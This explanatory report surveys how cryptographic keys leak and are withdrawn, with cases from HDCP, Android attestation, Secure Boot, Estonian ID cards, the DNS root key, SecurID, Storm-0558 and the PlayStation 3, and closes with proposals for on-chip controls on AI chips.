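The private keys in HDCP 2 screens have a different weakness. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can factor that product into the two primes can compute the private key. The 2012 specification uses a 1,024-bit key for each screen and a 3,072-bit signing key for DCP LLC.

According to McPherrin (2026) in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, websites stopped using 1024-bit keys more than a decade ago, but HDCP screens still have them. W3C's *Encrypted Media Extensions HDCP Version Registry* (2025) cites version 2.3 of the HDCP specification, published in 2018 for HDMI and in 2019 for DisplayPort, another type of video connection. Intel's *HDCP 2.3 RX Architecture* shows that a screen's private key consists of two 512-bit primes, whose product has 1024 bits. Intel's *F-Tile DisplayPort IP Design Example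 User Guide* also lists a 1024-bit key for the screen and a 3072-bit key for DCP LLC.

In September 2026, Stephen Weis, who works at the AI company Anthropic, came close to that size by factoring an 896-bit number from a public challenge with Claude, the company's AI model. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number's two primes. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. According to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026), Weis said that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of GPUs in data centres.

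A rough calculation supports him. The standard formula for this factoring method puts the work for a 1024-bit number at about thirty times that for an 896-bit one, or some 900 GPU-years. Ten thousand GPUs could do that in about five weeks. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November, AI agents at Google DeepMind found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys. On December 1, the monitoring website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) still listed 896 bits as the public record.

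Factoring one screen's public key is much less serious for HDCP than the 2010 leak, because it reveals only that screen's private key. With that key and the global constant, a pirate could decrypt recordings of films sent to that television, or build a recorder that impersonated it. DCP LLC could then revoke the television's identifier, which would shut out its owner as well as the pirate, and the pirate would need another 900 GPU-years to factor the next television's key. Extracting the private key from a television's chip may well be cheaper. The signing key, at 3,072 bits, is far too large to factor.

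Factoring spares the pirate from having to open the television. A screen sends its certificate to any player that requests it, and the certificate contains everything needed to start factoring. DCP LLC could remove the weakness by giving new screens longer keys, but the certificate has a fixed layout with room for only a 1,024-bit key, and players already in people's homes would probably reject any other layout.

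## How are leaked keys withdrawn from other devices already in use?

How easily a leaked key can be withdrawn has depended in practice on who checks the key and whether the manufacturer provided a way to replace it. Disc players and televisions are hard to update after they are sold. Phones, PCs and electronic identity cards can usually get new keys or software online, which should make withdrawing a leaked key easier.

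### Leaked keys from Android phones

Before a bank lets someone pay with its app, it may want proof that the app is running on a genuine, unmodified phone. The phone can sign a statement to this effect with an attestation key, and the bank's server checks the signature. Google (2019) required manufacturers to install such a key at the factory in every phone with Android 8.0 or later.

Many phones share each key, because apps could use a key unique to one phone to track its owner. The Android Open Source Project's *9.11. Keys and Credentials* describes one acceptable arrangement, in which all phones of a model have the same key until the manufacturer has made 100,000 of them. The manufacturer may then use a new key for each further 100,000.

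Manufacturers often deliver the keys in a file called a keybox, which they normally encrypt so that only one phone's hardware can open it. A-SIT Plus, which makes software for checking attestations, explains in *Leaked Keyboxes* that test tools also accept unencrypted keyboxes, and that some manufacturers or their suppliers have left unencrypted ones in phones on sale. Google forbids this but has no practical way to check for it automatically. Anyone who copies an unencrypted keybox can load it into a different phone.

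People who have modified their own phones use leaked keys to run apps that otherwise wouldn't work on them. A-SIT Plus thinks the keys are a poor tool for mass fraud because phishing is cheaper. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) disagrees, reporting that attackers use the keys to pass online identity checks, though Licel sells a service for detecting this.

Google revokes a leaked key by adding its certificate's serial number to a public list on the web. A bank's server looks up a phone's certificate on that list and can reject the phone if it finds a match. The phone does not have to receive anything, so its owner can't avoid revocation by staying offline or refusing updates. AACS revocations, by contrast, had to reach players on new discs.

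According to Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, revocation typically takes several days from the discovery of a leak, whereas AACS manufacturers were entitled to ninety days' notice. But Google has to discover the leak first. A-SIT Plus cites reports from phone hobbyists that keys sold online last from a few days to a couple of weeks, while Licel claims to spot misused keys two months early on average. Both could be right, since a key on public sale attracts attention that a careful criminal avoids.

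Google may also delay revoking a key that many phones share. If 100,000 phones use the same key and one copy leaks, revoking it makes all 100,000 look untrustworthy. The owners have done nothing wrong, and they can't replace the key because phones with factory keys don't support it.

Something similar may have happened to Google's own customers. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that owners of unmodified Pixel 4 and Pixel 5 phones could no longer make contactless payments, and that resetting the phones did not help. A volunteer on Google's forum attributed this to revoked keys, but a support worker reportedly called it a bug affecting 17,000 people. Google had also begun to require that phones with Android 13 or later have a security update from the past year to pass its strictest check, and these models no longer get updates. That rule should have affected far more than 17,000 people, so the cause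 remains unclear. One owner reported being offered €95 off a new Pixel.

### Certificates that last two months

Google's longer-term answer is to stop putting attestation keys into phones at the factory. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, described the replacement, called Remote Key Provisioning:

1. The phone generates a permanent key pair in its secure hardware, and the private key never leaves it.
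2. The manufacturer reads the public key and sends it to Google.
3. When the phone goes online, it generates new attestation keys and asks Google to certify them, signing the request with its permanent key.
4. Google checks the request and returns certificates that generally last up to two months. The phone then has to ask for more.

The factory no longer handles any private keys, so it cannot leak them. Phones also no longer need to share keys for privacy, because each app gets a different key and the attestation keys being certified are hidden from the Google server that identifies the phone. Google can therefore revoke a single phone. If a whole model has a flaw, Google can withhold new certificates from each phone until its owner installs the fix.

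The change has taken years. Bires expected to make the system compulsory with Android 13. A-SIT Plus says Android 15 required it, although Google describes support as optional even in that version. Phones that launch with Android 16 can use only the new system, but millions of people will keep older phones with factory keys for years.

In 2026 Google also replaced the root key, which signs the certificates below it. Phones using remote provisioning began to receive certificates under the new root in February and were due to use it exclusively by April 10. Phone owners didn't have to do anything, but everyone running a server that checks the phones had to add the new root. Bayton, a site about managing Android devices, warned that any server without it would now reject most modern Android phones.

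Phones with factory keys cannot move to the new root, so servers must keep trusting the old one as well. The replacement was planned and did not follow a leak. If the old root's private key did leak, Google could not withdraw it without making every phone with factory keys fail the check.

### Test keys and permanent keys in PCs

Secure Boot protects a PC against malicious software that loads before the operating system. The PC's firmware checks the signature on each start-up program and blocks any without a trusted signature. The firmware needs only public keys for this, and PC makers and Microsoft are supposed to keep the private signing keys secret.

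Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* describes the hierarchy of Secure Boot keys. The platform key, usually the PC maker's, is at the top. Below it are key exchange keys, whose holders can change the list of software the PC accepts and the list of software it refuses. Microsoft uses the second list for revocation.

AMI, a company that writes firmware for many PC makers, generated platform keys for testing and probably supplied them as examples. One was named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK". PC makers should have replaced these keys with their own, but many shipped products with them. The private half of one key leaked on the code-sharing site GitHub, in 2022 according to TechSpot or in 2023 according to Binarly (2025), the security company that found the problem.

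Binarly announced its discovery in July 2024 under the name PKfail. TechSpot reported that the leaked key was in over 200 models. Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) counts 813 products with any untrusted test key, including keys not known to have leaked. When people later sent in firmware for testing, Binarly (2024) also found such keys in cash machines, payment terminals and voting machines.

Microsoft could not fix this through its list of refused software. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-8105* explains that someone with the private platform key can alter the key exchange keys and both lists, and so remove any revocation. The PC needs a new platform key. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, told owners to install their PC maker's latest firmware and pointed to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces test keys. Each PC has to be fixed separately, and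 there seems to be no public count of how many have been.

The 2023 leak from the PC maker MSI was worse, because it included keys that no update can withdraw. These were private keys for Boot Guard, an Intel feature that checks a PC's firmware before it runs. The PC maker permanently writes a hash, or fingerprint, of its key data into the hardware so that an attacker can't substitute another key. Binarly (2025) pointed out in a conference talk that this also prevents the maker from replacing the key after a leak. An attacker still has to get altered firmware onto the PC, but Boot Guard will accept that firmware for as long as the PC lasts.

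### Replacing Microsoft's 2011 certificates

The largest change to Secure Boot was the replacement of Microsoft's original 2011 certificates because they were expiring, not because of a leak. The first expired on June 24, 2026. According to a Microsoft notice copied by itelio (2025), an IT company, the change affects all Windows systems released since 2012 except the Copilot+ PCs of 2025. It therefore tested how well a company can replace keys on a huge number of PCs when it knows the date fifteen years in advance.

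PCs without the new certificates still start. Microsoft (2026) presented the replacement as a way to keep protecting PCs against new threats. It had earlier warned organisations that PCs without the 2023 certificates would stop getting security fixes for the Windows start-up program by October 2026. It said these PCs would also reject other companies' start-up software if it had only a new signature.

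These PCs also stop accepting additions to the list of refused software, because a PC accepts changes to the list only if they are signed with a key it trusts, and future changes will be signed with the new key. Eclypsium, a security company, warned that attackers will be able to use any start-up program that Microsoft revokes after that point on these PCs.

Microsoft sent the new certificates through Windows Update, starting with PCs where it had good evidence that the update would work. The June updates extended this to more machines, as Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 and 10 June updates push Secure Boot certificates* (2026) describes. On some models, Microsoft paused the replacement because of a known fault or could not begin until the manufacturer supplied new firmware. Owners could do little about this from Windows, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft pauses Secure Boot certificate updates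 on some Windows 11 PCs* (2026).

Even with this caution, Windows Latest (2026) reported that some PCs failed to start after the June update or asked for the recovery key to their encrypted disks. It suspected that the 100 MB of disk space reserved for start-up files on older installations was too little, and that HP's recovery files had filled much of it.

At a public question session in July, an administrator said most of an organisation's Dell PCs had updated, but the OptiPlex 5000 models would not. Another asked HP why its customers had had so much trouble, including with full firmware memory. Neither company replied, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026). In September, the technology writer Tittel was still advising people to check their certificates after each monthly update and repair them if necessary, in *Post Patch Tuesday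 Secure Boot Cleanup* (2026).

It is hard to tell how common these failures were, because people whose PCs updated normally had no reason to complain. Microsoft wrote in a notice about the deadline, copied by itelio, that many people and organisations had finished and others had not, but it gave no percentage. It seems that the replacement did not cause widespread failures but remained unfinished months after the first deadline. Notebookcheck's *Windows Secure Boot certificates start expiring June 24* warned that some older PCs may never get a fix.

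The shortage of firmware memory also affects revocation, because the list of refused software has to fit there. Microsoft can refuse flawed programs individually, but each entry takes more space. Refusing the certificate used to sign them saves space, but also blocks harmless programs signed with it, such as older installation discs.

### Renewing Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to log in to public services, sign documents and collect prescriptions. In late August 2017, Czech researchers told the government about a flaw in the cards' Infineon chips. The chips chose the prime numbers for their RSA keys from too narrow a range, so an attacker could compute a card's private key from its public key with much less work than usual, without a leak or physical access to the card.

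The Register's *Kurat võtku! Estonia identifies security risk in almost 750,000 ID cards* (2017) reported on September 5 that Estonian authorities had closed the database of public keys, which an attacker would need. They let people keep using the cards because they knew of no misuse. According to later official figures, about 800,000 cards were affected, in a country of 1.3 million people.

Estonia risked losing most of its digital identity system before it had a replacement. The Estonian newspaper Vaba Eesti Sõna carried a report by the news agency BNS in which a police spokesperson said that if anyone cracked even one card, the state would have to close all the cards at risk.

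It used the time to develop an update. The cards could also use elliptic-curve cryptography, another public-key method, which the flaw did not affect. Cybernetica, an Estonian company that worked on the problem, recalled that the choice was quick because there were few alternatives. Most of the work was writing and testing the new card software, adapting the remote update system and getting banks and other services to accept the new keys.

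According to the University of Tartu, Estonian cardholders had already renewed their certificates online earlier in 2017, after researchers broke an older hash function. They could now renew them again from their own computers or at a government office. ERR News reported in *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely* that about 18,000 cards were too old for remote renewal, so their holders had to go to an office.

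On November 4, sixty days after the announcement, the authorities suspended the certificates on the 760,000 cards that people had not yet updated. A suspended card did not work online until its holder updated it. By December 8, people had updated about 330,000 of them, or 43%, according to *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), published by the state's information system authority (RIA). Holders of the rest had until March 31, 2018, to update them.

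Documents that people had signed before the flaw became known remained valid even after their keys were revoked. Each legally binding signature came with a trusted timestamp, which could prove that the holder had signed before an attacker could have known about the flaw.

Spain used chips with the same flaw, and its police deactivated the certificates on cards made since April 2015. ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president* cites a Spanish newspaper's estimate that this could affect more than 17 million cards. It also quotes Estonia's former president, Toomas Hendrik Ilves, as claiming that Infineon had known about the flaw since February but that neither Infineon nor the card maker, Gemalto, had told Estonia. If so, Estonia lost six months it could have used to prepare the update. EDRi, a European digital rights group, credited Estonia with exposing the problem at its own expense.

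### Five ways to withdraw a key

| Case | What was at risk | Devices affected | How the change reached them | Time taken | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android factory keys | Shared attestation keys | Perhaps 100,000 phones per key | Servers check Google's list | Usually days after discovery | Owners of phones with the same key |
| PKfail | Private half of a test platform key | Over 200 models | New firmware or a repair tool | Public warning in July 2024; no known end date | PC makers and owners |
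| MSI leak | Boot Guard signing keys | PCs with the matching hash | It could not | No end before the PCs wear out | Owners |
| 2011 Secure Boot certificates | Nothing had leaked | Most Windows PCs since 2012 | Windows Update, sometimes with new firmware | Unfinished in September 2026 | Microsoft, PC makers and administrators |
| Estonian cards | Private keys computable from public ones | About 800,000 cards | Online or at an office | 60 days to suspension, then about five months to renew | The state and cardholders |

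A list of revoked keys takes effect fastest when a server checks it, as with Android attestation. It works less well if the device doing the checking is offline. *Store certificate revocation status locally* (Chan) describes a change to Android's code that lets a phone accept a certificate without a connection if a check within the past 30 days found that it wasn't revoked. A key revoked the day after that check could keep working for almost a month. Someone also has to maintain the list, and if many devices share a key, revoking it harms honest owners as well as the thief.

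Expiry works even if nobody notices a leak. A stolen two-month Android certificate becomes useless once it expires, provided that whoever checks it looks at the date. But a legitimate device also loses access if it cannot renew its certificate because it has been offline too long or is no longer supported. The next example may come in 2027, when some of the certificates that PCs use to recognise Microsoft's update servers expire. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) urges organisations to review old devices before then. A PC that misses the change could lose the connection it would normally use to receive the replacement.

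With remote renewal, an honest owner can keep the device and get a new key. It was the best solution for Estonia, but the country had already built the update system, and even so some cards were too old. A device also needs a secret that still works to prove that it should get the new key. *T-Edge* (2024), a design for secure computing on small devices, explains that the service that supplies the device's keys may be able to replace a secret that an attacker has learned if it is in battery-powered memory, but not if the manufacturer wrote it into one-time fuses and left no spare ones. Renewal also stops if the organisation running the server closes, unless another takes over its keys.

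Version counters block flawed software rather than individual keys. The device stores the lowest version number it will accept and raises it after an important fix, so an attacker can't reinstall an older version that still has a valid signature. One number can exclude every earlier version, so it takes less space than a list. An offline device keeps its old minimum until someone updates it. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, there may be no newer version to install, and a service that requires one will shut out every owner of the device. Counters also don't protect against a stolen signing key, because the thief can sign malicious software with a higher version number.

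Physical replacement is the only complete remedy for keys that the hardware can't change, such as those from the MSI leak. It works for devices that never go online, but somebody has to find them, and a cash machine or voting machine may be in use for many years. If the maker no longer exists or refuses to pay, the owner must buy a new device or accept the risk. A government can prepare for this better than most companies. Schneier on Security's *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw* (2017) quotes the lessons Estonia published after its crisis, which included expanding its capacity for both remote updates and physical replacement, and relying less on a single kind of digital identity.

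## Have any keys that a whole system depends on stayed secret?

Some keys that a whole system depends on appear to have stayed secret, unlike those of AACS and HDCP. The best example is the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns internet names into numerical addresses. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates those names, has relied on such a key since July 2010, and there is no public sign that anyone has stolen or computed it.

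The root key is a signing key, so its private half can stay in a few guarded machines, whereas every film player has to contain a secret. The authority can still protect the secret it uses to make the players' keys, as long as nobody can work it out from those keys. As far as anyone knows, this is true of AACS device keys, but it was not true of HDCP's.

### How the root key works

To find example.com, a computer asks a resolver, a server usually run by its internet provider. The resolver asks the root servers where to find .com, then asks .com's servers where to find example.com. Someone who forged one of the replies could send the user to an impostor's site.

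DNSSEC, a set of security extensions to DNS, adds signatures to DNS replies. *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* (Müller, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) describes how these signatures form a chain. The root signs a fingerprint of .com's public key, .com signs a fingerprint of example.com's public key, and example.com signs its own address. A resolver with the root's public key can check the whole chain without holding any secret.

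The root key certifies other keys, which last for three months and sign the root's records. It can therefore stay offline except for a few hours a year.

### Three of seven people

The private key is kept in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant machines that compute signatures internally. IANA, the part of ICANN's work that includes managing the root, sets the rules for them in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). The key may leave a module only in protected form, for backup or for transfer between guarded facilities. If anyone loses track of a backup in transit, IANA must treat the key on it as compromised and never put it into use.

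IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the ceremonies at which people use the key, usually four a year, at an eastern and a western site. Branscombe's *Key change* (2026) reports that the August 2026 ceremony took place in El Segundo, California. Three of seven "crypto officers" must insert their credentials into the module one at a time. No officer may be affiliated with ICANN, the ICANN subsidiary that operates the key, or Verisign, which manages the three-month keys. IANA publishes the PIN for every smartcard, 11223344, so the protection comes from the guarded rooms and from the safe deposit boxes that only the officers have keys to.

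IANA encrypts the backups with another key, splits that key into seven shares and gives the shares to people outside the three organisations. Any five shares can restore the key. Each holder must prove every year that they still have their share.

In 1979, Adi Shamir published what is now the standard way to split a secret. In a simple version, any two holders can recover the secret together. The secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets one point on the line. Any two points determine the line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one holder learns nothing about the secret. To require five holders, the method uses a curve that takes five points to determine.

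In threshold signing, the holders sign with their shares without reassembling the key. An RSA signature on a number m is mᵈ, where d is the private key and the arithmetic is modulo the public product of two primes. If two holders have shares d₁ and d₂ that add up to d, each can raise m to their own share. Multiplying the results gives mᵈ¹ × mᵈ² = mᵈ, a valid signature, and neither holder has seen d. More elaborate versions let any three of seven holders sign.

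For the DNS root, three officers unlock a module that contains the whole key, so someone who could break open a module would not need the officers. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a US government diagram from before the root had a key, shows a stricter arrangement in which several organisations each hold a fragment of the key.

Requiring people to meet also creates a risk that they can't. Each signature made with the root key is valid for at most 21 days and normally must expire within 180 days of being made. If the ceremonies stopped for long enough, the signatures would run out and resolvers that check them would reject every answer. During the COVID-19 pandemic, IANA signed nine months' worth of keys at a single ceremony in April 2020 and did the same in February 2021.

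### The first replacement, a year late

ICANN replaces the root key from time to time to limit how long anyone has to steal or compute it. Every resolver that checks signatures has to learn the new public key before the switch, and most do so automatically. ICANN publishes the new key with a signature from the old one, and a resolver trusts it after seeing it continuously for 30 days. The delay stops a thief who has the old key from installing a replacement immediately.

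ICANN planned the first switch to a new root key for October 11, 2017. Some 12,000 resolvers had recently begun to report which root keys they trusted, and about 4% of them reported only the old one. According to Müller and colleagues, 13% of internet users could have lost the ability to look up names in the worst case. ICANN postponed the switch two weeks before the date.

Further study suggested that few people depended on the unprepared resolvers, and ICANN went ahead with the switch on October 11, 2018. More than two weeks later, ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover Summary and Next Steps* (2018) reported that only a handful of resolvers had had problems. Two internet providers had outages that might have been related to the switch. Müller and colleagues, who had helped monitor it, agreed that users had few problems. They also found that queries to the root servers rose sharply after ICANN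 revoked the old key in January 2019.

### What broke in October 2026

The second replacement took eight years. ICANN blamed the pandemic and a change of security modules for part of the delay. IANA generated a new key in April 2023, but the move to new modules required another. It generated the second key a year later and published it on January 11, 2025. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had adopted the second key.

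The switch took place on October 11, 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the switch had gone as planned and said it was looking into reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS.

The known failures were small. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* cites an administrator who said some Zimbra mail servers running older versions of Ubuntu could no longer look up signed domains, so emails were stuck. An ASUS customer reported that a router had only the old key.

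In *ASUS missed the key*, Niiranen (2026) tested another ASUS router whose latest official firmware, released six weeks before the switch, had the same defect. The main Reddit page loaded, but its images did not, because they came from addresses that the router would not look up. Google's and Cloudflare's resolvers found the same addresses. The router's DNS software relied on manufacturers to supply new root keys through updates, and ASUS had not done so, although the new key had been public for 21 months. Volunteers who write alternative firmware for ASUS routers had added it in February.

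This was one owner's router with signature checking turned on, so it does not show how many customers had the problem. But a planned replacement can fail this way even when the old key is still secret and everyone knows the date.

An emergency replacement would be much harder. If someone stole the root key, resolvers would need 30 days to trust a newly published one automatically, and in the meantime they would rely on the stolen key's signature to authenticate it. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027, and IANA does not expect to generate the next one until April 30. Between those dates, resolvers will have no backup root key.

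### The signing keys of AACS LA and DCP LLC

There seems to be no public record of anyone obtaining AACS LA's signing keys. With the key that signs host certificates, the maker of a copying program could give it a new certificate number whenever AACS LA revoked the last one. Instead, hobbyists extracted certificates from licensed programs, and MakeMKV's users lost access when a new disc carried an updated revocation list. This is decent evidence that those people did not have the signing key, but someone else could have stolen it and never used it.

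DCP LLC is a closer comparison because it had two central secrets in the same system. The matrix became public in 2010, but the private key that signs HDCP revocation lists apparently did not. Devices contained numbers computed from the matrix, but only the public half of the signing key. The comparison is imperfect because pirates had much less to gain from forging a revocation list than from forging a television's keys.

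### Secrets stolen from the authority

Attackers can also obtain a central secret without opening a device. In March 2011 the security company RSA announced that intruders had taken information about SecurID, its system of login tokens. Each token displays a new code every minute, computed from the time and a secret number called a seed. The customer's server needs the same seed to check the code, and RSA also kept copies.

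In June RSA acknowledged that attackers had used the stolen information against Lockheed Martin, an American defence company, and offered many customers new tokens. About 40 million tokens were in use at the time. RSA did not say publicly exactly what was stolen, but former employees told *Wired* in 2021 that the intruders had reached the seeds. Because RSA kept copies of the seeds, intruders could steal many customers' secrets from one place.

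SIM cards have the same structure. Each card shares a secret key with the phone company to encrypt calls. In February 2015 *The Intercept* published documents from Edward Snowden, a former US National Security Agency contractor, describing how British and American spy agencies had collected SIM keys in bulk in 2010. The agencies reportedly intercepted the keys as Gemalto, the largest maker of SIM cards, sent them to phone companies. Gemalto agreed that the agencies had probably broken into its office networks, but denied that this could have led to a massive theft of keys.

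Both companies had long lists of individual secrets rather than a single key that opened everything, but copying a list gave a thief much the same power as a master key would have. A signing system doesn't need such a list.

Signing keys can be stolen as well. In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China used one of the company's signing keys to forge login tokens for email accounts. The group read the US commerce secretary's mail and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had got the key.

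The panel found two mistakes that made the theft worse. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing such keys by hand after a replacement contributed to an outage. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but Microsoft's email service also accepted it for organisations. IANA's rules address the first mistake by requiring staff to destroy a replaced key at the next ceremony at each site. Staff deleted the 2010 key in May and August 2019.

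Microsoft could not have copied the rest of ICANN's precautions, because its service has to sign tokens all day and the key it uses can't be locked in a safe and taken out only when a group of people gathers. Such a company can use a rarely needed offline key to certify short-lived online keys, as the DNS root does, so that a stolen online key soon becomes useless.

### A key computed from two signatures

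Sony's PlayStation 3 checked the signature on its system software, and only Sony had the private key. In December 2010 the hacking group fail0verflow announced that the key could be calculated from Sony's signatures.

Sony used a signature method that requires a fresh random number, k, for every signature. In simplified form, a signature consists of two numbers, r and s, which satisfy

s × k = z + r × d.

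Here z is a fingerprint of the software, r depends only on k, and d is the private key. Anyone can see s, z and r, but one equation isn't enough to find both unknowns, k and d. A second signature normally adds another equation but also a new unknown k.

Sony used the same k each time. Suppose r is 3, and two pieces of software with fingerprints 4 and 14 have signatures with s values of 5 and 7. The equations are then 5k = 4 + 3d and 7k = 14 + 3d. Subtracting the first from the second gives 2k = 10, so k is 5 and d is 7. The real calculation uses enormous numbers and keeps only remainders after division by a large prime, but the steps are the same.

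With the private key d, people could sign their own software and the console would accept it as Sony's. Sony could correct its signatures and use new keys in later consoles, but it could not replace the first code that runs at start-up in consoles already sold. The attackers needed only files that Sony had distributed to the public, so they could recover the key without leaving the traces on Sony's network that a theft might.

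### Which precautions help?

| How the secret escapes | Cases | What helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from the authority or a supplier | SecurID, Storm-0558, reportedly Gemalto | Few copies, offline storage, several people for each use, prompt destruction | Insiders collude, or an intruder gets a guarded machine to sign a forgery |
| Computation from what the authority issues | HDCP matrix, PlayStation 3 | Published and reviewed methods, tests of real output, long keys | A programming mistake or new mathematics |
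| Extraction from a device | 09 F9, the AACS 2 keys from PowerDVD | Public keys where possible, a different secret in each device, protected chips | The owner has the device and plenty of time |

A precaution against one kind of failure may not prevent another. If Sony had required seven people to approve every signature, fail0verflow could still have computed the key. A perfect signature method would not have protected Microsoft from a thief with a copy of the key. Threshold signing can avoid keeping a whole signing key in one place where a thief could find it, but it can't keep a film key from the player's owner, because the player has to use that key without outside help.

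The DNS root key is well protected against all three. It never enters a resolver, and IANA's policy limits what staff may sign with it. By the standard formula, factoring this 2,048-bit key would take about a billion times as much work as factoring a 1,024-bit key. ICANN nonetheless plans to change to a different signature method, introducing a new key in 2027 and retiring the RSA key in 2029, according to Domain Brief.

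### Thefts that nobody discovered

Copying a key doesn't change it, so the public record contains only the thefts that somebody noticed or admitted. An unrelated leak revealed the Gemalto operation five years later. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the Storm-0558 intrusion, using detailed logs that many customers did not have. A spy agency with the DNS root key would have good reason to use it rarely, to avoid detection.

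The record is also biased in the other direction. A key that stays secret for twenty years doesn't make news, so a list of famous leaks makes secrecy look more hopeless than it is.

Sixteen years without a known theft is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a root key had a 17% chance of being stolen every year, about one in twenty such keys would still last that long. The key may also have stayed secret partly because most criminals have easier ways to deceive people. To exploit it, an attacker would also have to get false replies to the victim, and even then a secure website's certificate might expose the impostor.

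The ceremonies are better evidence that the key has stayed secret than the absence of a scandal is. They limit when anyone can use the key, require outsiders to take part and leave a record. None of this rules out a secret copy, but a thief would have to defeat several independent checks, whereas in 2007 one person could search a PC's memory for a key at home.

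## Could the keys that enforce worldwide limits on AI chips stay secret?

Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised processors, known as AI chips or GPUs, working together in a data centre for weeks or months. Only a few companies can make the best ones, and the United States restricts their sale to China. Some researchers want to build such restrictions into the chips and hope rival states could later use the same features to enforce a treaty on AI.

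The authorities enforcing the limits would need signing keys, which they could lock away as ICANN does with the DNS root key. They would also need a secret inside every chip, and the chip's owner might be a government they want to restrain.

### Chips that need a licence

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes adding a security module to every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was up to date and, where required, it had an operating licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically. Either could stop renewing the licence if it learned that someone had smuggled the chip, or if the chip's user refused a legally required check.

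The licence would be a short signed message. The chip would need only the authority's public key to check it, so nobody could learn to make licences by taking a chip apart. Each licence would have to name one chip, or the owner could use it on other chips.

RAND, an American research organisation, examined a version called offline licensing in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, also published in 2024. In this version, the chip can check its licence without an internet connection. RAND also considered selling chips in fixed sets that exchange data quickly only among themselves, to stop buyers from combining thousands of them for a large training run.

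*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system, flexHEG, that would let the chip enforce detailed rules. A second processor, the guarantee processor, would sit beside the AI chip and check whether its work complied with the rules, such as a limit on the computation used to train a model. A secure enclosure around both would protect them from tampering. The parties could change the rules later with an update.

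*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) presented an earlier version of the idea as a tool for international governance. CNAS also suggested that on-chip features could help enforce future international agreements. Both proposals would let one state check another's claims about its chips without seeing that state's data or models.

The simplest proposal only establishes where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its attestation key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds, even at the speed of light. A chip in Singapore could answer much sooner. By delaying the reply, the owner can only make a chip seem farther away.

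This works only while no one has copied the attestation key out of the chip. A cheap computer in Singapore with a copy of the key could respond in place of a chip running in Shenzhen.

According to *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a rebuilding.tech policy proposal, timing checks could start soon because advanced chips already have the necessary functions, but other mechanisms may need years of research. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate security for its own design.

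### What was close to becoming law

By early December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring location checks but not licences. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, although it had passed one every year for more than half a century.

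The Chip Security Act may not depend on keys. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by someone with no legal training, quotes the version that a House committee approved in March. That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and periodic audits of the buyer's premises would count as one. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company declarations and location signals as other options.

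According to the same report, Congressman Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said they could build the tracking. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate. That would be much closer to the CNAS proposal.

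Nvidia has already started to track some chips. On November 30 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in GPU rental must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It estimates their location partly from communication delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites.

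No government appears to have adopted flexHEG or agreed to a treaty that relies on it. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that China's government objected even to the American bills when members of Congress moved to add them to the defence bill in July.

### Is an off switch itself a hazard?

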